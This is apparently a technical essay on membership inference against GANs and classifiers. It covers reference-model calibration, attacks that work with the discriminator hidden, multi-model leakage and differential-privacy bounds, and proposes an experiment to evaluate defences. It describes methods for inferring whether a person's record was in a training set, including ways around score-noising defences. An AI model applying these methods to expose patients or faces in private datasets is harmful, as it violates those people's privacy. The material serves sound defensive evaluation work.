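A discriminator might give a neatly written 1 a high score and a smudged 8 a low one, whether or not it trained on them. If this happens every time the developer trains the GAN, the difference belongs to the digits, and adds to the between-record spread. The score of a single digit also changes from one training run to the next, because the network starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. These changes make up the between-run spread. A simple model of a score is

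score = the record's usual score + gap (if it is a member) + run noise

where the usual score is the average over models that did not train on the record.

Suppose the gap is 0.10, the between-record spread is 0.19 and the between-run spread is 0.05, all with normal distributions. The total spread is √(0.19² + 0.05²), or about 0.20. This limits an attacker who applies a single threshold to every record to an advantage of at most 0.20.

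An attacker who knows each record's usual score can subtract it. The remainder averages 0.10 for members and 0 for non-members, with a spread of only 0.05. A threshold halfway between these averages flags 84% of members and 16% of non-members, so the advantage is 0.68. Confident identifications increase even more, from 0.5% to 14% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The table compares this case with two others that have the same gap and almost the same total spread.

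| Between-record spread | Between-run spread | Advantage, single threshold | Advantage, usual score known | Advantage, one reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The last column is lower because a reference model's score also contains run noise, and subtracting that score adds its noise to the target's. Averaging the scores of ten reference models would raise the 0.52 to 0.66. In the bottom row, subtracting one reference model's score adds more noise than it removes, so the attacker would do better to subtract only a small fraction of that score.

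A developer who trained one GAN would see practically the same histogram in all three cases, with the same Bhattacharyya coefficient and total variation distance, so they couldn't use either measure to tell the cases apart.

Run noise protects members only if it differs from record to record. If one run raises every score by 0.2, the attacker can estimate the shift from the average score of all candidates and subtract it. The protection also weakens if the developer releases several models trained on the same data. In the bottom row, an attacker who averaged the scores of four independently trained discriminators would have an advantage of 0.40 instead of 0.21.

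### Difficulty calibration

Researchers call this kind of correction difficulty calibration. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived a version of it from a model of training as a random process, in which parameters θ become more probable as their total loss on the training data falls:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−total training loss / T)

The "temperature" T controls how random training is. Under this assumption, the best attack compares the model's loss on a record z with a threshold specific to that record:

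evidence of membership = (τ(z) − loss on z) / T

Here τ(z) is the typical loss on z among models that did not train on it. If τ(z) is low, the record is easy, and a low loss is only weak evidence of membership. A higher T weakens the evidence. This agrees with the example above, where only randomness between runs protects members from a well-informed attacker.

In Sablayrolles and colleagues' own experiment on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 30 reference models to set a threshold for each image raised the attack's accuracy only to 77.6%, from 77.1% with a single threshold. They suggest that the thresholds were hard to estimate, and note that most lay close to a central value. Adjusting for each record's usual loss helps little if those losses are similar.

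Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, found larger gains with a simpler method, which subtracts a reference model's score for each record from the target model's score. The table gives results with one reference model. The "gradient norm" measures how much a record would change the model in a further training step.

| Data and signal | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
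|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, loss | 0.676 | 0.731 | 71.2% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient norm | 0.678 | 0.787 | 71.9% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100, loss | 0.911 | 0.903 | 91.1% | 82.9% |
| Credit records, loss | 0.542 | 0.648 | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| MNIST, loss | 0.505 | 0.519 | 50.8% | 51.3% |

On CIFAR-10, calibrating the loss raised the attack's AUC but lowered its accuracy. Calibration helped most at low false-positive rates, where the uncalibrated attack was close to guessing and the calibrated one could pick out a group of members with high precision.

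Watson and colleagues use a simple attack to explain the loss of accuracy. It labels a record a member if the target model classifies it correctly and the reference model doesn't. This attack rarely mislabels an easy non-member, because both models get it right, but it misses every member that the reference model also classifies correctly. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) describes a related problem, in which subtraction raises the scores of some non-members whose large losses would have ruled them out. The attack in *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) therefore gives a neural network both the original and the calibrated score. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, newer attacks of this kind work well with few reference models but don't outperform LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, once the attacker has more than 128.

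### What MIMGAN's tests leave open

The total variation distance between pooled scores, which Shateri and colleagues treat as an upper limit on attackers' performance, limits only attacks that use only the score. Mukherjee and colleagues write these attacks as f(D(x)). An attacker with reference models can also use the sample x itself, so the attack can take the form f(D(x), x).

The difference could be large. On MNIST with the strongest privacy setting, MIMGAN had a gap of 0.04 and a total variation distance of 0.09, which implies a spread of roughly 0.18. If nearly all of this spread came from variation between runs, reference models would raise the advantage only slightly above 0.09. If the between-run spread were 0.03, about the same as the *total* spread for the ordinary GAN, the advantage could reach 0.50. Both are rough figures that assume normal distributions, but the published results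 don't rule out either.

We can't tell from MIMGAN's design whether its wider score distributions would stop an attacker with reference models. Its penalty may disturb training differently in each run, which would add run noise. It may also lead the discriminator to give higher scores to the same digit shapes in every run, which would add between-record spread and give little protection.

MEGAN, which pulls scores towards 0.5, needs the same test. Its reported gap of 0.00 could have been 0.004 before rounding. With that gap, an attacker who knew a digit's usual score would have an advantage of 0.68 if the score varied by only 0.002 between runs.

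### Can an attacker afford reference models?

One reply is that few attackers could use reference models, because they would have to train many GANs and would need data similar to the developer's. Both could be serious obstacles if the target is a large image model trained on private medical scans. Jebreel and Sánchez, who found LiRA much weaker against well-trained classifiers, also cite evidence that small mismatches between the reference models and the target can cause more false positives. In another study they cite, two runs of the same attack agreed on less than 40% of the records that either run flagged.

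The reply is less convincing for the MIMGAN experiments. The attacker in those tests already has a pool of 70,000 digits that includes the training set, and could train reference GANs on random samples from it. The networks are also small, with fewer than 10 million parameters in total. Sebag and colleagues trained 20 reference models for their attack on an MNIST GAN.

Even one reference model can help an attacker, and it need not match the target's data and design exactly. *GAN-Leaks* tested calibration on attacks against generators trained on celebrity photographs. In the black-box tests, the reference GAN had a fixed design unrelated to the targets' and had trained on a separate collection of faces, Labeled Faces in the Wild. Calibration improved the attacks against every GAN tested. These results don't show how well it would work on discriminator scores.

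An attacker who holds the model's parameters may not need to train a reference model from scratch. Watson and colleagues continued training a copy of the target model on other data so that it began to forget its original training records. Using this copy as the reference raised the loss attack's AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.676 to 0.708, a little over half the gain from a separately trained reference model. Someone with a leaked discriminator could try the same method.

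The effort of training reference models is an obstacle for outsiders, but not for a developer testing a defence, who already has the training data and the code.

### How weak tests flatter a defence

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five defences for image classifiers and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage about tenfold. They blame averaging results over whole datasets, using attacks that ignore how a defence works, and comparing defences with poorly tuned versions of differential privacy.

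Averages can hide how exposed individual images are. In a test on 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the images, LiRA found about 4% of members overall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the most exposed image, with the false-positive rate measured across training runs, it recognised membership 99.9% of the time. The average for the 500 most exposed images, the top 1%, was only 63%, which still understated the worst case.

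Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical. Aerni and colleagues instead plant 500 "canaries", records designed to be as easy to expose as the worst real ones, and train 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries in its training data. Mislabelled images work well as canaries for ordinary classifiers, since a model has to memorise them.

Testing on mislabelled canaries changed the ranking of the defences. One defence trains its final model only on synthetic images, never on the private data. It looked like one of the most private on average, but LiRA found 72.2% of its canaries. *RelaxLoss*, which spreads out training losses, also did badly: LiRA found at least about 30% of its canaries. This is the closest available test of a spread-widening defence against reference models, but it is severe because few real records are as exposed as mislabelled canaries. RelaxLoss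 also changes the train-test gap, not only the spread.

The attack has to suit the defence too. The defence HAMP replaces a classifier's confidence values with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. Against HAMP, LiRA, which relies on confidence, found only 2.1% of members. Aerni and colleagues found almost three times as many by ignoring confidence and checking whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image.

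Another defence, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate, on each record, only the models that weren't trained on it. SELENA came with a proof that a record's own prediction reveals nothing about its membership, but the proof didn't account for the influence of similar records. LiRA identified 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, and 52.7% when each canary had a duplicate that might also be in the training data.

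None of the original evaluations of the five defences included a differentially private classifier with more than 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues trained one to 91% accuracy by adding very little noise. Its formal guarantee was meaningless (ε was above 10⁸), but attacks on other defences of similar accuracy found at least 5.5 times as many canaries. MIMGAN's evaluation has the same weakness, because the differentially private model it was compared with produced much less useful images.

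All these experiments used CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the rates are for an attacker who can choose the best threshold. Jebreel and Sánchez point out that an outsider can't do that. A developer who claims that a defence protects everyone should still test the most exposed records.

### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody appears to have tested MIMGAN or MEGAN with reference models. A decisive test could use the methods of Aerni and colleagues at a modest cost:

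1. Take 14,000 MNIST digits and train 64 MIMGANs, each on a random half, so that every digit is a member in about 32 runs. Do the same with ordinary GANs of the same design.
2. Stop training both kinds of GAN at the same raw-score gap, and check that the defence lowers the accuracy of the LOGAN attack as before.
3. Subtract each run's average score to remove shifts that affect every digit. For each digit, compute the average and the spread of its scores over the runs that did not train on it. The averages show how much digits differ from one another, and the spreads show how much run noise remains.
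4. Attack each GAN with LiRA, using the other 63 of the same kind as reference models. Report the advantage and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.
5. Repeat the test with about 100 canaries among the digits. Wrong labels would have no effect on a GAN that trains without labels, so the canaries should be unusual images, each different from the rest.
6. Compare the results with those for a differentially private GAN tuned to give equally good images.

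64 GANs and 100 canaries would give about 3,200 guesses about non-members. That is enough to measure a false-positive rate of 1% fairly well, but a rate of 0.1% would allow only three mistakes, so a reliable figure at that rate would need more runs.

If LiRA's advantage stayed near the pooled distance of 0.09 against MIMGAN but was much higher against the ordinary GANs, this would be strong evidence that a defence can protect members without closing the gap. If LiRA did about as well against both, the wider spread would protect members only from attackers who use the same threshold for everyone.

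## Does limiting what the attacker sees help?

Limiting what the attacker sees often helps. A developer who keeps a GAN's discriminator private can push an attacker's success below the minimum that the train-test gap would otherwise guarantee, without changing the model. How well this works depends on how much the generator has memorised, and the protection ends if the discriminator leaks. Classifiers are harder to protect this way, because a classifier has to return a prediction for the record the attacker wants to test.

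### The same GAN without its discriminator

Wu and colleagues attacked three of their face-generating GANs twice, once with the discriminator and once without it.

| Constraint on the discriminator | Gap (log scores) | AUC with the discriminator | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.581 | 0.729 | 0.549 |
| Weight clipping | 0.113 | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.106 | 0.506 | 0.497 |

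Hiding the discriminator of the unconstrained GAN removed nearly four fifths of the attack's margin over guessing. The discriminator's train-test gap stayed at 0.581 because hiding it involved no retraining. The other two GANs had almost no leakage to remove.

An attacker without the real discriminator has to build a substitute by training a new GAN on the target's synthetic images, as in the black-box attack of Hayes and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also gave their attacker 30% of the training photographs and 30% of the photographs not used for training, to help the substitute imitate the original.

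The substitute is a worse guide because it learns about most of the training photographs indirectly. The original discriminator trained on the photographs themselves, the generator learned from that discriminator's gradients, and the substitute learns from the generator's images.

Hiding the discriminator's scores can also bring the best attack's advantage below the train-test gap. No defence can do this while the scores stay visible, because the coin-tossing attack, which needs each record's score, guarantees an advantage at least equal to the gap.

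Limiting access can't make the best possible attack stronger, since an attacker who has the whole GAN can also generate images and use only those. But 0.549 comes from one attack, and a better one might extract more information from the same images.

### Counting nearby images

The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a generator gives no score or label for a record that an attacker wants to test. The attacker can only check whether any of the generator's output is suspiciously close to the record.

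The Monte Carlo attack, which Mukherjee and colleagues used to test privGAN, does this by counting. It comes from Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*. The attacker collects n synthetic images g₁, …, gₙ and gives each candidate record x the score

f(x) = (number of synthetic images within distance ε of x) / n

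A generator that has memorised x should produce more images near x. The attacker labels the highest-scoring half of the candidates as members.

The attack depends strongly on how distance is measured. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, so Hilprecht and colleagues first reduced each image to the 40 numbers (120 for colour pictures) that best capture how the images in a dataset differ. They set ε so that exactly half the candidates had at least one synthetic image within that distance. With a million synthetic digits, an attack took about seven minutes on a rented computer and cost roughly ten US cents.

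They ran the attack on single records and, as in the privGAN tests, on whole sets, here of 100 members and 100 non-members. A regulator could use the set version to check whether a company trained a model on certain records without permission. The table compares this attack with LOGAN's attack on the discriminator, for GANs trained on a tenth of each dataset. Random guessing would be right half the time.

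| Data | Single records: discriminator | Single records: images only | Sets: discriminator | Sets: images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.5% | 51.6% | 60% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 51.3% | 100% | 65% |

On CIFAR-10, hiding the discriminator cuts the attacker's advantage on single records from 0.95 to 0.03, partly because the generator was poor. Its images were so blurry that Hilprecht and colleagues couldn't identify the objects in them, and a generator that can't produce recognisable objects can't reproduce particular training images. A better generator might not get the same protection from hiding the discriminator.

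On Fashion-MNIST, the images appear to reveal more about sets than the discriminator does. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, the LOGAN attack made poor use of the discriminator, because the best attacker with the whole GAN can't do worse than the best attacker with only its images.

The results for sets also show how small leaks add up. With single-record accuracy of 51.3%, an average of 51.3 of the 100 top-ranked records come from the member group. That count has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the member group should supply more of the top 100 about 64% of the time, close to the 65% Hilprecht and colleagues measured. With 1,000 records in each group, the same calculation gives about 87%, if records leak independently. An attack that is nearly useless against one patient could still reveal that a hospital's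 records were in the training data.

### Searching for the closest image

*GAN-Leaks* replaces counting with a search for the image closest to the record among all those the generator can produce. The smaller the distance between the two, the more likely the record is a member. For photographs, the distance combines pixel differences with differences in visual features that a separate neural network measures.

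How well the attacker can search depends on access. An attacker who has only synthetic images picks the one nearest to the record from, say, 20,000. Some services also let users choose the generator's input z to control the picture, and an attacker can then adjust z step by step to bring the output closer to the record. With the generator's parameters, the attacker can calculate which change to z would help most. All three versions use a reference GAN for difficulty calibration.

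The table gives AUCs for GANs trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs. The first column shows the best of three attacks that use only synthetic images, and the last shows LOGAN's attack on the discriminator.

| Target | Images only | Choice of input | Generator's parameters | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| DCGAN | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
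| VAEGAN | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

For the first three models, the discriminator is by far the most revealing part. Developers usually discard it after training anyway, so they lose nothing by keeping it private. VAEGAN is different because it is trained partly to reconstruct the training images. Its generator memorises them, so a developer who withheld only the discriminator would still be publishing the more revealing part.

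These tests were fairly easy for the attacker, because the training set contained either all of a person's photographs or none of them. When the training photographs were chosen at random, simpler versions of the attacks on PGGAN, without a reference GAN, reached only 0.51 with images and 0.54 with the generator's parameters.

The size of the training set makes the largest difference. The next table shows results for WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, trained on records of intensive-care patients.

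| Training records | Images only | Generator's parameters | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 8,192 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

With 8,192 patients, hiding the discriminator reduces the attack from near certainty to slightly better than guessing. With 512, it hardly helps, because the synthetic records alone give the attack an AUC of 0.94. PGGAN, trained on photographs, shows the same pattern. When the attacker had only the generated images and no reference GAN, the AUC was 0.99 for 512 training photographs, 0.79 for 2,048 and 0.51 for 20,000.

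Hilprecht and colleagues found something similar for variational autoencoders, generative models that learn by compressing and reconstructing records. When they raised the number of training digits from 6,000 to 24,000, the accuracy of the Monte Carlo attack on sets fell from almost 100% to 58%, but an attack that used the model itself stayed at 98.5%. More data seems to reduce what a model's output reveals about its training data well before it stops the model from memorising.

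The discriminator's gap does not show what the generator has memorised. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2022) makes this objection to Wu and colleagues' definition of generalisation. A discriminator that gives every record a score of 0 has no gap, even if the generator outputs copies of its training data.

### How much can a fixed number of synthetic records reveal?

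Attacks improve slowly as the attacker sees more synthetic images. Against PGGAN, the substitute-discriminator attack had an AUC of 0.51 with 64 images, 0.56 with 20,000 and 0.57 with 100,000. A developer might therefore hope to release a limited number of records safely without any special training method.

Lin and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind. Suppose a developer trains an ordinary GAN on m records and releases n synthetic ones. Under certain assumptions, the release satisfies differential privacy with any chosen ε and a failure allowance δ of roughly

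δ ≈ (n/m) · 2ΔΓ / (ε(1 − e^(−ε)))

Here Δ is the largest output a discriminator can give, and Γ measures how hard it is to express the differences between generators by adding up discriminators. The argument goes as follows:

1. Replacing one of the m training records changes a discriminator's average output on the training set by at most 2Δ/m.
2. If training brings each generator very close to its own training set, as the discriminators measure closeness, then two generators whose training sets differ in one record must be close to each other.
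3. If the discriminators can express every difference between generators, this closeness limits how differently the two generators distribute their synthetic records.
4. Each released record gives an observer a little evidence about which generator produced it, so n records give up to n times as much.

The guarantee is weak. With Δ = Γ = 1 and ε = 1, δ is about 3.2 × n/m, so a developer who trains on 100,000 records and releases 1,000 synthetic ones gets a δ of 3.2%. Publishing 1,000 of the real records, chosen at random, would give a stronger guarantee of ε = 0 and δ = 1%, because each person would have a 1% chance of exposure. Once the number of synthetic records reaches about a third of the number of real ones, δ passes 1 and the guarantee provides no protection.

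Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is no better than the rate for releasing raw data, and conclude that developers need other techniques for meaningful protection. They also show that for a single synthetic record and a very small ε, no proof could give a better rate.

The assumptions are demanding too. The discriminators' outputs must be bounded and change smoothly with their parameters, which is realistic for many networks. The third step holds for some GANs, such as those whose generators can be run backwards, but not for all. The simple formula's most troublesome assumption is that training is almost perfect. Any remaining error adds to δ in proportion to n, however large the training set is. With 1,000 synthetic records and ε = 1, an error term above about 0.0006 pushes δ past 1.

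A second result applies directly to membership inference, even when the attacker can draw unlimited synthetic records. The attacker's advantage can't exceed the total variation distance between the generated records and the real population. Lin and colleagues' bound on this distance shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much training data. In the *GAN-Leaks* experiments, attacks weakened much faster than that as the training set grew.

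This second bound assumes the model of training from Sablayrolles and colleagues, in which parameters become exponentially less probable as the training loss rises. Lin and colleagues say this assumption is unlikely to hold strictly in practice. The bound also contains unknown constants, so developers can't calculate it for a particular GAN. It supports the observation that larger training sets make synthetic data safer, but developers can't use it to certify that a particular release is safe.

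### Adding noise to a classifier's scores

A classifier has to return an output for the attacker's record, but a developer can make that output less informative. *MemGuard* (2019) does this by adding noise to the confidence scores in two phases. It first looks for a small change to the scores that would cause an attacker's model to misjudge membership. It then applies that change with a calculated probability, within a formal limit on how much usefulness the scores may lose. The predicted label stays the same, but the confidence that a picture shows a cat might change from 97% to 70%.

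*MemGuard* shows experimentally that adding noise to a classifier's scores works well against attacks that read them. But an attacker can ignore the scores and call every correctly classified record a member. This attack's advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy, which the noise leaves unchanged because it never changes a predicted label. Against the shopping classifier that Bentley and colleagues examined, the advantage stays at 0.34 however much of this noise the developer adds.

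The main difference between a classifier and a GAN is that hiding a GAN's discriminator removes the signal that its train-test gap measures, whereas a classifier's accuracy gap shows in its predicted labels, which users need.

Noise on the scores may still protect people from confident identification. The simple label attack against the shopping classifier wrongly labels 65.9% of non-members as members, so a positive result is weak evidence that any one shopper was in the training data. An attacker can do better by querying slightly altered copies of a record and checking how often the label stays the same, because classifiers tend to give more consistent answers around records they trained on. Aerni and colleagues used a similar method to get around HAMP, the defence that randomises confidence values.

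Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, tested such an attack on classifiers and regression models trained on UTKFace, a set of over 23,000 face photographs. They made 30 noisy copies of each photograph and recorded how often a model's answer was right and how often it changed. Using only these answers, the attack reached an AUC of 0.694 on a model that estimates age, 0.565 on one that predicts gender and 0.602 on one that predicts race. With full outputs, attacks on models for the same tasks had reached 0.767, 0.657 and 0.793. Removing the scores therefore weakened the attacks but didn't stop them, although the comparison isn't exact because the race model's reported accuracy was 98% in one experiment and 80% in the other.

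### Several models from one dataset

An attacker's access can also grow without any change to the models, because companies often train several models on one dataset. For instance, they may use the same faces to train one model to estimate age and another to recognise expressions. Huang and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker can query all of these models.

Their attacker sends a record to each model and collects the outputs, along with measures such as loss and confidence. Another classifier learns from reference models how these combined outputs differ between members and non-members. The table compares AUCs for the most revealing single model and for three models together.

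| Data | Best single model | Three models together |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (faces) | 0.793 | 0.925 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 0.649 | 0.732 |
| FairFace (faces) | 0.758 | 0.863 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.829 | 0.886 |
| Blog posts, fine-tuned language model | 0.832 | 0.888 |

On UTKFace, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. Even when the attacker saw only labels, the three models together gave an AUC of 0.775, close to that of the best single model with full outputs.

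An extra model can never reduce the best attacker's advantage, because the attacker can ignore it. If the models leak independently, their evidence multiplies, so three outputs that are each twice as likely for a member as for a non-member are together eight times as likely. Models trained on the same data usually overlap in what they memorise, and Huang and colleagues give a formula for how much this overlap reduces the attacker's gain. With three equally leaky models, the gain is a factor of 3 if their signals are uncorrelated, but only 1.5 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5.

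They tested the formula by pairing a gender classifier for CelebA with each of six other classifiers. The AUC tended to rise more when the other classifier's internal features differed more from the gender classifier's. This supports the formula less than it seems to, because the largest gain, 0.158, came from adding a classifier for big noses. In the main experiment, that classifier leaked far more than the gender classifier when each was attacked alone (0.649 against 0.521), so most of the gain may come from adding a leakier model.

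The number of models has a clearer effect. Going from three CelebA classifiers to six raised the AUC from 0.656 to 0.782. (The same three tasks gave 0.732 in the main experiment, so results vary noticeably between set-ups.)

A developer who measured each model's train-test gap, or attacked each model separately, would see no change when the company released another one. Attacking the age model for skin lesions alone gave an AUC of only 0.521, yet that model's outputs contributed about 7% of the combined attack's predictive power. Training one network for all the tasks leaks less. On UTKFace, the combined attack had an AUC of 0.799 against the shared network, compared with 0.960 against separate networks in the same test. But the shared network predicted race correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a separate network.

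Huang and colleagues argue that seeing more outputs can't leave an attacker worse off. They didn't test GANs, but the argument applies to any release, including several synthetic datasets generated from the same patients' data.

### When restricted access is a real defence

Restricting access protects members if the best attack on everything still visible is weak. Stopping the old attack isn't enough. Hiding a GAN's discriminator meets this standard fairly well on average when the GAN was trained on thousands of patients, at least against the attacks researchers have tried, but not when it was trained on a few hundred. Adding noise to the scores of a classifier with a large accuracy gap doesn't meet it either.

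The restriction also has to last. If the discriminator leaks, the AUC against PGGAN rises from 0.56 back to 0.91, because restricting access doesn't change the model itself. A developer can lower this risk by deleting the discriminator instead of keeping it private. Publishing only a fixed set of synthetic records, with no control over the generator's input, also gives an attacker less information than an open service would.

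Averages can hide exposed individuals here too. The tests of generators report accuracy or AUC rather than the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. If a generator trained on 20,000 photographs reproduced 20 of them almost exactly and revealed nothing about the rest, the AUC would be 0.5005. Anyone who knew those 20 people could recognise them in the synthetic data without running an attack.

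## Can privacy be guaranteed while the discriminator overfits?

Privacy can be guaranteed while the discriminator overfits if the guarantee has to cover only the generator. A developer can train discriminators on real data without any protection, keep them secret, and add noise to the signal they send to the generator. The discriminators can then memorise their training data without weakening the guarantee. If the developer also wants to release a discriminator, the guarantee has to cover it too, and a strong guarantee forces its train-test gap to be small.

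### How differential privacy limits every attack

A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[output in O | first dataset] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output in O | second dataset] + δ

The output is everything the developer releases. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. Researchers call the guarantee pure when δ is zero.

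An attacker's rule for answering "member" picks out a set of outputs, so the definition applies to it directly. Compare training on a dataset that contains someone's record with training on the same dataset after another record has replaced it. The probability of the answer "member" is the true-positive rate (TPR) in the first case and the false-positive rate (FPR) in the second. This gives a limit that appears in *That which we call private* (2019):

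TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The same reasoning for the answer "non-member" gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging leads to

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) credits this bound to Humphries and colleagues. Yeom and colleagues had earlier proved a looser bound, e^ε − 1, for pure differential privacy. The table compares the two bounds with δ = 0.

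| ε | Yeom's bound | Tighter bound | Highest TPR at a 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.46 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 19.1 | 0.91 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 22,025 | 0.9999 | 99.995% |

Yeom's bound tells us nothing once ε is above about 0.69, because it then exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, as *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) points out. Nobody can improve on the tighter bound in general, because some procedures reach it. One example is a program that releases a single bit about a patient's membership, which is correct with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1 the bit is right 73% of the time, and the attacker's advantage is 0.46, equal to the tighter bound.

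These limits hold for each record separately, so a good average can't mask a few badly exposed people. They also hold whatever the attacker knows, even if the attacker has reference models or chooses the rest of the training data. The published tests of MIMGAN and MEGAN don't support a comparable claim.

The guarantee covers one record, however, and a person may have several. If someone has ten photographs in the training set, an ε of 0.1 per photograph can add up to 1 for that person. The guarantee also depends on what "differ in one record" means. Yeom and colleagues replace a record, whereas Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*, add or remove one. Replacing a record takes one removal and one addition, so an ε of 1 for adding or removing a record can become 2 for replacing one, which raises the highest possible advantage from 0.46 to 0.76.

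### A private discriminator must have a small gap

If the developer releases a differentially private discriminator, the limit on attacks is also a limit on the gap. Wu and colleagues prove this in two steps:

1. Replace one training record and retrain. Differential privacy ensures that the discriminator's expected score on any given record changes by at most a factor of e^ε. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the change is at most e^ε − 1. A training procedure with this property is called stable.
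2. Now look at the score of the record that dropped out. The discriminator no longer trains on it, so it has become an ordinary unseen record from the same population. The average fall in its score is therefore the generalisation gap, which can't exceed e^ε − 1 either.

At ε = 1 this limit is 1.72, which doesn't help because a gap in raw scores can't exceed 1 anyway. The earlier result that the raw-score gap is never larger than the best attacker's advantage gives a better limit of 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1. None of this applies to the original GAN's log scores, since the first step needs a bounded measure.

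Wu and colleagues' second theorem bounds the probability of a large gap in a particular training run. As printed, the probability of a gap of at least t is at most 2·exp(−2t²/(mε²)), where m is the number of records. This bound gets weaker as the dataset grows. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, it is above 1 for every possible raw-score gap, so it gives no information.

Their experiments don't test either theorem, because they used Lipschitz constraints and no differentially private training. (The paper's appendix also contradicts the main text by listing a learning rate of 0.0004 for every GAN with the original objective, constrained or not. If the appendix is right, a lower learning rate can't explain why the constrained GANs leaked less on faces.)

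The converse of the theorem is false, so a small gap doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose a discriminator scores everyone 0.5, except for one particular patient, who scores 1 if they are among the 10,000 people in the training set. The gap is at most 0.00005, but anyone who looks up that patient's score learns with certainty whether they were in the training set. The training procedure therefore doesn't satisfy pure differential privacy for any finite ε.

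A large gap does rule out a strong guarantee. If the raw-score gap averages g over training runs, ε must be at least ln((1 + g)/(1 − g)). For the discriminator that averages 0.9 on training data and 0.6 on held-out data, g is 0.3, so ε must be at least 0.62.

### Adding noise to the discriminator

The most direct way to make a GAN private is to protect the discriminator's training. Frigerio, de Oliveira and colleagues (2019) do this with DP-SGD in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Networks*. For each update, they calculate how each real record would change the discriminator's parameters, shrink any change that is too large, and then add noise. They update the generator as usual.

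The generator needs no noise of its own, because anything computed from a private output without going back to the data is just as private. This property is called post-processing. The guarantee therefore covers both networks, and the developer could publish the discriminator too. But with a small ε, the discriminator can't overfit much.

### Hiding the discriminator and adding noise to its signal

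If the developer plans to release only the generator, the noise can go somewhere else. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, train a Wasserstein GAN as follows:

1. Split the training data into many subsets, for example 1,000, and train a separate discriminator on each. Use no noise.
2. Generate a batch of synthetic images and pick one discriminator at random to judge them.
3. For each image, calculate which small changes to its pixels would most raise the discriminator's score. This gradient is the only thing derived from real data that goes to the generator.
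4. If the gradient is longer than 1, shorten it to 1. Then add random noise, with standard deviation σ, to each of its components.
5. Use the noisy gradient to update the generator. This also requires knowing how the generator's parameters affect the pixels, but that calculation doesn't involve real data and so needs no noise.
6. Keep a running total of the privacy cost. At the end, discard the discriminators and release the generator.

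In symbols, the generator's update uses

[clip(∂D/∂image) + noise] × ∂image/∂θ

where θ stands for the generator's parameters.

The privacy proof relies only on the gradient having a length of at most 1. Changing one training record could at worst reverse the gradient, a difference of at most 2, which the noise has to hide. The proof does not depend on how well the discriminators generalise, so the guarantee would be the same even if each discriminator scored its own training records 1 and all other real records 0, a gap of 1.

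In an invented worst case, a discriminator has memorised one patient so thoroughly that its gradient points one way if the patient is a member and the opposite way if not. With σ = 10, an attacker who saw one noisy gradient would have an advantage of at most 0.08. After 100 such gradients the limit would be 0.68, so the developer has to count steps. Splitting the data helps because each patient's record affects only the steps that use the discriminator trained on it, about one in 1,000.

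Some overfitting is likely in this design. If a developer splits MNIST's 60,000 training digits into 1,000 subsets, each discriminator trains on only 60 digits, and in the *GAN-Leaks* experiments, discriminators trained on 64 records revealed membership perfectly. Chen and colleagues also pre-train the discriminators on the private data, alongside a temporary generator, without weakening the privacy guarantee. The temporary generator has no privacy protection, so the developer must not release it.

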